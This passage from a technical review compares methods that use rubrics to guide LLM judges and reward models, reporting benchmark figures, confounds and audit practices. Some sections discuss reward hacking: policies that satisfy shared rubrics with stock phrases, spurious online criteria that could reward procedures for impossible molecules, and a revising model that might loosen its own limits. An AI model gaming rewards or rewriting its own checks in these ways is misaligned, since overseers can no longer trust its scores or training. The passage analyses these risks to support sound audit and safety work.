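Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, trains the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to reject misleading ones. It needs only preference labels. The effect of a rubric is measurable as the judge's margin for the correct answer over the wrong one, $\bar l$:

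$$m(r)=\log p(l\mid c,r)-\log p(\bar l\mid c,r)$$

If $m(r)$ is the margin with rubric $r$ and $m_\emptyset$ is the margin with no rubric, a rubric is helpful when $m(r)>\max(0,m_\emptyset)$ and misleading when $m(r)<\min(0,m_\emptyset)$. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a 60% chance with no rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this chance to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still prefers the correct answer but by a smaller margin.

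For each training case, the method samples 16 rubrics and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. The rubric writer learns from these pairs through DPO. The judge learns through GRPO, with rewards for picking the right response and for recognising whether its rubric is helpful or misleading. After training, if the judge labels a new rubric misleading, it discards the rubric and judges again without one.

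On four benchmarks, the Qwen judge averaged 74.7% with ordinary preference training and no rubrics, 75.6% with its own rubrics, and 78.5% with C2, about the same as the 78.4% it got with rubrics from a model four times its size. The Tulu judge averaged 55.0% without rubrics, 52.8% with its own, and 58.3% with C2, but 70.4% with rubrics from the larger model. Training the judge to reject rubrics contributed slightly more than training the rubric writer. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the C2 version of Qwen was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary version.

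C2 still beat the ordinary judge when the ordinary judge voted over enough attempts to use the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't fully explain C2's lead. However, the C2 judge trained on almost three times as many examples, because each preference pair also appeared with a helpful rubric and with a misleading one. Like the filter in OpenRubrics, C2 can keep rubrics that reflect labellers' biases.

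### Fixed guides learned from 100 cases

*Beyond Rubrics* replaces per-prompt rubrics with one fixed guide for each domain. Its method, Eval-Skill, starts with 100 labelled cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the judge's attempts at them alongside the right answers and proposes five workflows, such as checking every factual claim before considering style. The method tests these workflows on the same 100 cases, keeps the best two and adds a merged version. DeepSeek then adds principles with conditions and examples to each of these. The version that scores best on the 100 cases becomes the guide, which the judge reads before every case in the domain.

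With these guides, Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.04% to 70.48%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 68.27% to 86.78%. A simpler way of writing one guide per domain produced about nine tenths of the gain for DeepSeek but less than half for Qwen.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. On safety, Qwen went from 69.6% to 93.3% and DeepSeek from 68.0% to 96.4%. A judge could make much of that gain by learning that RewardBench 2 usually counts a refusal as the better response to a harmful request. Learning this policy from 100 examples is useful to a developer who wants it, but the gain is weaker evidence that the guide has captured what makes responses good in general.

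The guides also give the judge information it would lack in ordinary use. Each domain of RewardBench 2 tests for a particular kind of fault, and the judge in the experiment receives the guide for the right domain. When Qwen3-8B used the guide for staying on topic to judge factuality, its accuracy fell from 52% to about 41%. A deployed system would have to pick the guide itself, so it would run the same risk of mislabelling as Weng and colleagues' system.

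But the guides can't consist only of one benchmark's conventions, because some of them transferred to another benchmark. A guide learned from RewardBench's reasoning questions raised Qwen's accuracy on RM-Bench's maths questions from 70% to about 93%, while the guide learned from RM-Bench itself raised it to 82%. The chat guides transferred less reliably, as one would expect if standards for conversation differ more between benchmarks than standards for maths.

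On HealthBench, where physicians' criteria determined the labels, guides raised accuracy only from 53.5% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 53.0% to 58.4% for DeepSeek. *Beyond Rubrics* attributes the small gains to the medical knowledge required and to the similarity of the responses, which all came from Qwen3-8B. The gains may also be small because no simple rule, such as preferring refusals, explains most of the labels.

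The researchers also had the judge choose the best of eight new responses, with and without a guide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which didn't have the guide, compared the two choices and generally picked the guided one. Where the guide helped less, the researchers suspect the guide's priorities differed from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

### Matching human rubrics with learned criteria

Support Vector Rubrics, a method from Sun and colleagues, comes closest to human rubrics on RubricBench. They argue that self-generated rubrics describe good responses in general, but a judge needs criteria that separate two close responses. In their method, GPT-OSS-120B reads pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. These criteria go into a shared bank of about 1,000.

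For each criterion $i$, the judge says whether each response passes and which is better. These verdicts become a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25, positive if they favour response $y_a$. The total is

$$F(x,y_a,y_b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,y_a,y_b)$$

where $w_i\ge0$ is the criterion's overall weight and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt, which a small network estimates from the words in it. Training minimises $\log(1+e^{-F})$ on pairs in which $y_a$ is the preferred response. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the gap between two scores, so the method resembles Go and colleagues' compositional model, with a far longer list and weights that depend on the prompt.

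After each round, the method finds pairs that $F$ ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. A language model writes new responses that are plausible but slightly worse than the preferred ones, then proposes criteria to tell them apart. When judging, the system uses only the six criteria with the highest combined weight and relevance.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench when it judged with the bank, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the bank.

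Most of this gain depended on weights fitted to preference labels. When Sun and colleagues weighted the same six criteria equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%, only 5.3 points above the judge's accuracy with its own rubrics. In Dawes's examples, by contrast, equal weights did nearly as well as fitted ones, or better. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test set, but both sets may still reflect the same annotators' standards. Training a scalar model on the same pairs would help show how much the criteria themselves contribute.

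On ordinary benchmarks, where surface features mislead less often, the learned criteria barely helped. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 78.5% with its own rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. Within RewardBench 2, the learned criteria raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5% to 81.9% but lowered it on safety from 83.3% to 72.4%, the same pattern as with DeepSeek's self-generated rubrics.

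The learned criteria also differed from the human ones. The two rubrics led to different choices on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. Both were wrong on 42 pairs, not many more than the 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the rewritten text. A policy trained on the learned criteria might therefore give advice when users want the work done.

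### Shared and task-specific rubrics in training

A policy trained with a shared rubric can also learn to satisfy it with the same phrases every time. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, give this kind of reason for using specific rubrics to train a model that reviews research papers. A generic rubric can't specify the evidence, experiment or section that matters in a particular paper. The comment "add more baselines" might satisfy the criterion "suggests a concrete revision" for almost any paper.

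The method writes a separate rubric for each paper and type of weakness. GPT-5.4 reads several of the policy's attempts, a human-written reference and a reference it generated itself, then writes hard constraints and weighted requirements. During GRPO, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. Any response that violates a hard constraint gets zero, and the others get a score based on the weighted requirements.

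These rubrics are specific, but they also contain information from the references and the policy's mistakes. Any advantage over a shared rubric could come from that information rather than from their specificity, as with Gunjal and colleagues' prompt-specific criteria.

A shared text can also be too complicated for the judge. *Beyond Rubrics* describes a single guide for JudgeBench, whose questions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The guide had separate branches for different kinds of question. It helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which apparently had trouble following the branches.

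### What each comparison changes

A claim that "rubrics help" can combine three separate questions: whether the criteria are fixed or adapt to the prompt, whether people or models wrote them, and whether anyone tuned them on labels.

RubricBench comes closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the criteria. Its human-written and generated rubrics are both specific to the prompt, and neither kind was fitted to preference labels, though the annotators checked some of theirs against other responses. Eval-Skill replaces untuned criteria for each prompt with a guide for each domain, tuned on preference labels. Its success could come entirely from the labels, so it isn't evidence that fixed criteria are better. Support Vector Rubrics also adds labels, along with learned weights and adaptive selection from a fixed bank of criteria.

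One of Kawabata and Sugawara's ablations gives a cleaner estimate of what labels add. It keeps the ordinary judge and per-prompt rubrics but trains the rubric writer on preference labels. Compared with rubrics from an untrained writer, this raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 4.1 points with Tulu and 0.7 with Qwen. Hu and colleagues compared shared with separate criteria, and Saha and colleagues compared free plans with lists, but a model wrote the guidance in every condition.

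None of these comparisons includes a short, universal list of criteria written by people and not tuned on labels, although this design has the longest history. Adding such a list to RubricBench as a fourth condition would take little work, since the pairs and the other rubrics already exist.

| Study | Judge | Guidance | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven language models | Human rubrics for each prompt, no labels | 22 to 28 points above the judges' own rubrics | Selection favoured pairs that mislead judges |
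| *Beyond Rubrics* | Qwen3-8B | Its own rubric for each prompt, no labels | 57.0% to 50.6% | Safety accounts for most of the loss |
| *Beyond Rubrics* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Its own rubric for each prompt, no labels | 68.3% to 68.7% | Opposite effects cancel out |
| *Beyond Rubrics* | Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Machine-written guide for each domain, tuned on 100 labelled cases | 57.0% to 70.5%, and 68.3% to 86.8% | Labels come from the same benchmark, and the judge gets the right domain's guide |
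| Kawabata and Sugawara | Qwen3-8B, trained on preferences | Machine-written rubrics for each prompt, tuned on labels, which the judge can reject | 74.7% to 78.5% | The C2 judge had more training examples |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Machine-written bank, selection and weights tuned on labels | 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8% | Training data and test share a source, and most of the gain depends on the weights |

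## Keeping a fixed core and adapting the rest

Sun and colleagues' system chooses different criteria for each prompt, but from the same bank. In other designs, a judge writes some of the criteria and the rest are fixed. The fixed part may be a few broad headings, a rubric for each type of task or a list written by people. In some of these designs, the criteria also change while the policy is training.

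### Fixed headings for images and video

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward-Flex, a model that compares two generated images or videos. Its developers chose three headings for every image: semantic alignment (whether the picture matches the prompt), visual quality and aesthetics. Videos get three similar headings, with more attention to motion and camera work. The model reads the prompt, looks at both candidates, and writes narrower criteria under each heading. It can also add new headings. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction". The model then picks a winner under each heading and an overall winner.

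In the first stage of training, GPT-5.2 evaluates 45,000 pairs of images and 45,000 pairs of videos in this format, and the judge learns to imitate these evaluations. In the second stage, which uses DPO, the judge evaluates each new pair twice. If only one evaluation picks the candidate that people preferred, training favours that evaluation. If both are wrong, the developers discard them. If both are right, GPT-5.2 picks the one whose reasoning is more flexible and more closely tied to the case, and people check its choice.

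The human labels can't justify that last rule, because both evaluations match them. The rule reflects the developers' preference for flexibility. A judge trained this way might learn to include a heading on storytelling when it evaluates a plain product photo, although GPT-5.2 is supposed to reject additions that don't fit the case.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences. UnifiedReward-Think is an earlier judge with a fixed checklist, and a version of it was the starting point for UnifiedReward-Flex.

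| Judge | Images, GenAI-Bench | Images, MMRB2 | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, MJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, imitation only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| With DPO, but no pairs of two correct evaluations | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Full method | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

After imitation training alone, the flexible judge did worse than the fixed checklist on three of the four tests. Training on pairs of correct evaluations then added 0.8 to 1.9 points. Flexibility may explain the gain, but the pairs also gave the judge more training and more of GPT-5.2's judgments about good reasoning. Training another copy to favour the less flexible evaluation in each pair would help separate these explanations.

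Wang and colleagues also used the judge to train an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. The generator's score on UniGenBench, which tests how well images match their prompts, rose from 59.4 to 74.0, compared with 68.9 when UnifiedReward-Think was the judge. The training prompts also came from UniGenBench. On two other benchmarks, the lead over UnifiedReward-Think was only 1.3 and 1.4 points.

The reward in this experiment combines two win rates against the other images in the group. One averages the wins under the three fixed headings, and the other counts overall wins, which is the only place where added headings can matter. Each is standardised within the group before they are mixed:

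$$\hat A=\alpha\,\hat A_{\text{headings}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{\text{overall}}$$

The developers set $\alpha$ to 0.7. The generator scored 73.4 with the fixed headings alone ($\alpha=1$) and 71.1 with the overall verdict alone ($\alpha=0$). The fixed headings were therefore enough to produce almost all of the gain, though the judge still wrote its own criteria under them. No ablation removes or replaces a heading, so there is no evidence that these three are better than a different three.

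Fixing a heading also doesn't determine what the judge scores under it. In one published example, the prompt asked for a video of a woman pouring water from a kettle, with a still camera. The camera moved in the first video but not in the second. Under semantic alignment, the heading meant to cover instructions, the judge scored the videos 1 and 9 for the camera, but 9 and 1 for how realistically the water poured. The first video won that heading despite breaking an explicit instruction. The judge then scored the water again under visual quality, so the first video's main strength counted twice.

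### A rubric for each type of task, with up to two additions

AdaptRubric keeps more of the standard fixed. It judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer, using up to ten screenshots. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes eight categories of task, such as finding information, deleting things and sending messages, with a general category for anything else. Each category has a fixed rubric that lists steps to check, common pitfalls and special rules. Sodhi and colleagues suggest a similar division for ARGO, with global criteria and a local part.

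A model sorts the instruction into a category, and a second model may add up to two criteria. Each addition must rest on explicit words in the instruction, and the model can abstain if it has nothing reliable to add. If $R_c$ is the category rubric and $R_f$ the additions, the final rubric is

$$\mathcal R=R_c\oplus R_f,\qquad \mathcal R=R_c\ \text{ if } R_f=\varnothing$$

where $\oplus$ means that the program appends the additions as a separate block. They can't rewrite the category rubric, although the judge still has to reconcile the two if they conflict.

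In one test, the user asked an agent to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note, and the agent put it below the existing text. With only the category rubric, the judge passed the run because the right words were in the right file. With only the additions, it checked the position but misread the order of the lines. With both, it correctly failed the run.

Xiong and colleagues removed each layer separately and then both, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the judge. Accuracy was 86.9% with both layers, 84.9% with only the category rubric, 85.2% with only the additions and 81.5% with neither. The category rubric alone adds 3.4 points and the additions alone add 3.7, but together they add only 5.4, so the two layers seem to prevent some of the same errors.

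The fixed part is mostly machine-written. Claude Opus 4.6 derived the category rubrics from 232 agent runs already labelled as successes or failures, and revised any rubric whose verdict did not match a label. The developers chose which runs to use, what sections each rubric would have and how many criteria a model could add.

The results are harder to interpret because the runs came from two collections of phone tasks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, and AndroidWorld also supplies the phone tasks in the accuracy benchmark. Averaged over eight judges, AdaptRubric was 5.5 points more accurate than ZeroGUI, a judge with a generic template, on phone tasks and 4.9 points more accurate on web tasks. On the three desktop systems, its lead was at most 0.4 points. The web result suggests that the rubrics can transfer, but the desktop results show that they don't always help.

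The developers also trained a policy on MobileWorld with AdaptRubric's verdicts, which raised its success rate from 19.7% to 23.9%. A policy trained with a simpler judge, DigiRL, reached 23.1%, a difference of about one task out of 117.

### Adding criteria during training

AdaptRubric's category rubrics stay the same however the policy changes, which leaves time for reward hacking if a policy finds a gap in them. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for such gaps at every training step. They start from a rubric that people wrote for each prompt and repeat four steps:

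1. The current policy and a control policy write responses to the same prompt. The control is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of these responses. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with positive weights.
3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
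4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses on the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The reward is the points earned divided by the total positive points. A new criterion can't have a negative weight, so "invents a source" has to be written as "avoids inventing sources".

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum that includes some criteria missing from the rubric, with weights $w_I$. If $g_U$ is the training update under the true reward and $g_R$ the update under the rubric, then

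$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion with the right weight tightens the bound. But the argument assumes that each new criterion belongs to the true standard. By the same reasoning, a spurious criterion with weight $v$ would add $v$ to that factor.

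Rezaei and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests. The figures are win rates.

| Training criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics and a fixed universal list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
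| Human rubrics and comparisons with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human rubrics and comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after correction for length. The new criteria raised the corrected score by 2.4 or 3.5 points. On this measure, the universal list did almost as well as comparisons with the previous step. The online criteria did better on Arena-Hard. Comparing pairs of responses generally worked better than looking at one response at a time.

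The method has some safeguards. The human criteria always remain in the rubric, and o3-mini must base each new criterion on something in the responses. It is also instructed to look for signs of reward hacking. On a separate evaluation set that uses only human criteria, the policy scored 61.0 when trained with human rubrics alone and 62.7 or 63.2 with the online additions. But no person or independent test approves a new criterion before it affects the policy.

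### Revising weights and wording

Adding criteria doesn't help if the judge gives credit for things a response doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines vary by region, yet it gets the credit.

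To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, they gave it 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, so the judges responded to the missing content, but far too little.

The MetaRubric method trains the policy in stages and keeps the rubric fixed during each stage. The judge scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Each prompt also has a second version with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, so a response that ignores the fact should lose credit on one of them. A small model provides another reward by answering fixed multiple-choice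 questions using only the response.

Between stages, MetaRubric changes the weights. It groups criteria by severity and by how they relate to the changed fact. The weight of criterion $k$ in group $g$ is

$$w_k=\omega_h e^{\tau_g},\qquad \tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

The base weight $\omega_h$ is 4 for a feature that is nice to have, 5 for one a response should have, 6 for a requirement and 8 for a serious fault to avoid. $L_g$ is how often responses fail the criteria in the group, $\bar L$ is the average over groups, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. If responses fail one group 70% of the time and the average is 40%, the group's weight rises by about 3%. Each weight stays within a factor of 1.2 of its base, and a separate rule prevents a minor criterion from overtaking a more serious one.

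A language model may also rewrite an unclear criterion after reading one of the policy's responses. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The change takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgments by more than 0.02 across 20 held-out cases and a second review finds that the original requirement hasn't changed.

These checks are less independent than they sound, because GPT-5.4-mini scores the responses, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference judgments. The same model that kept giving credit for deleted content therefore decides whether new wording is better. The threshold is also low, since changing a single verdict moves agreement by 0.05 if each case contributes one verdict.

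The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three other training algorithms. The first three columns show accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and the last three show accuracy scores on HealthBench's hardest conversations.

| Policy | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
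| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO every time, but at least 70% of each gain came from switching to another algorithm. Adaptation does seem to matter within the method. When Fan and Yoon froze both the weights and the wording, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO. They trained each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

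### What changing criteria does to an audit

An auditor who wants to know what a policy was trained to do has to look at both the fixed part of the standard and the limits on the rest.

| Design | Set in advance | What adapts | Limits on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Three headings and their share of the reward | Narrower criteria and extra headings | Extra headings count only in the overall verdict |
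| AdaptRubric | Eight task categories and their rubrics | Criteria for one instruction | At most two, based on explicit words |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Human rubric for each prompt | Extra criteria at each training step | Based on differences between actual responses |
| MetaRubric | Original requirements, order of severity and multiple-choice questions | Weights and wording | Bounded weights and two checks on wording |

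When criteria change, rewards from different stages are no longer comparable. Rezaei and colleagues publish the criteria for one chemistry prompt, which asks for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal. The human rubric has 51 positive points, and comparisons with the original policy added 43 more. Suppose a response earns 40 of the first 51, for a reward of 0.78. If the same response also earns 10 of the new points, its reward drops to 50 out of 94, or 0.53.

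Changing the criteria during training doesn't disrupt GRPO, which compares responses only within a group scored on the same criteria. But it makes the training curve hard to interpret, because a rising reward could come from better responses or an easier rubric. A designer therefore can't use the curve alone to decide which checkpoint to keep.

New criteria can also outweigh the fixed ones. The human rubric for the glyoxal prompt deducts 10 points for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. The added criteria include 4 points for a step-by-step procedure, 3 for monitoring the reaction, 2 for purification and 3 for an economic analysis. A response with an impossible molecule and all four additions would score 10 points lower than an otherwise equal response under the human rubric, but 2 points higher under the combined one, so a policy trained on the combined rubric could learn to write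 detailed procedures for impossible molecules.

Under another addition, the synthesis should start from glyoxal unless there is a strong reason to use something else, which is looser than the human requirement. The human criterion remains, so a response that starts from another material still loses that criterion's 5 points. In MetaRubric, new wording replaces the old, so a loose revision that passed both checks would weaken the requirement.

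One way to protect the core is to give it a guaranteed share of the reward. UnifiedReward-Flex comes close to this by standardising its two win rates separately, so that large differences in the overall verdict can't overwhelm the fixed headings. Online Rubrics Elicitation adds all the points together, which doesn't protect the core in this way. However, standardising can turn small judging errors on the core into large differences in reward when every response does about equally well there. A few serious prohibitions may need their own rule, such as a cap on the reward, which carries the same risks as other gates.

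The number of criteria is also a problem. Rezaei and colleagues trained on 1,500 general prompts three times over, and their algorithm wrote about eight new criteria per prompt each time. That makes about 36,000 new criteria, compared with 15,528 written by people. An auditor could read a sample but could easily miss a rare and harmful criterion.

Reading only the final rubric isn't enough either. Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B with MetaRubric's final rubric held fixed, which recovered 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 20.7% on a dental benchmark. The HealthBench score was 9.0, lower than the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the sequence of changes matters because each version addressed the errors the policy was making at the time. If so, the final rubric is a poor description of what trained the policy, and an auditor needs every version. By the end, 45.2% of the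 10,448 HealthBench criteria had changed at least once in their wording or in how they related to the altered fact.

For a meaningful audit, the designer would have to score some responses in the same way throughout. The designer could set aside prompts and responses with human verdicts, hide them from the policy and the model that revises the rubric, and score them under every version of the rubric. If a revision makes the scores agree less with the human verdicts, the designer has a reason to reject it. The designer should also score new responses from each checkpoint under the original rubric, as in Rezaei and colleagues' evaluation set, because old responses can't reveal a fault that the policy has only just learned.

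The judge used for these checks and its instructions must also stay the same. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini kept different shares of the credit in the deletion test, so swapping one for the other could look like a change in the policy. The limits on revision also need to be outside the revising model's control. If it could raise its own cap on weights or drop a prohibition, an update could change the fixed core. A log should record each version of the criteria with its weights, the responses that prompted the change and the steps at which it was in force, so that an auditor can recalculate any reward.

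The core will sometimes need to change too, since the people who wrote it may have left something out. The designer can score the same saved responses under the old and new versions before switching. This will show which responses gain from the change, so that people can decide whether those responses deserve the higher scores, but it won't make the two scales equivalent.
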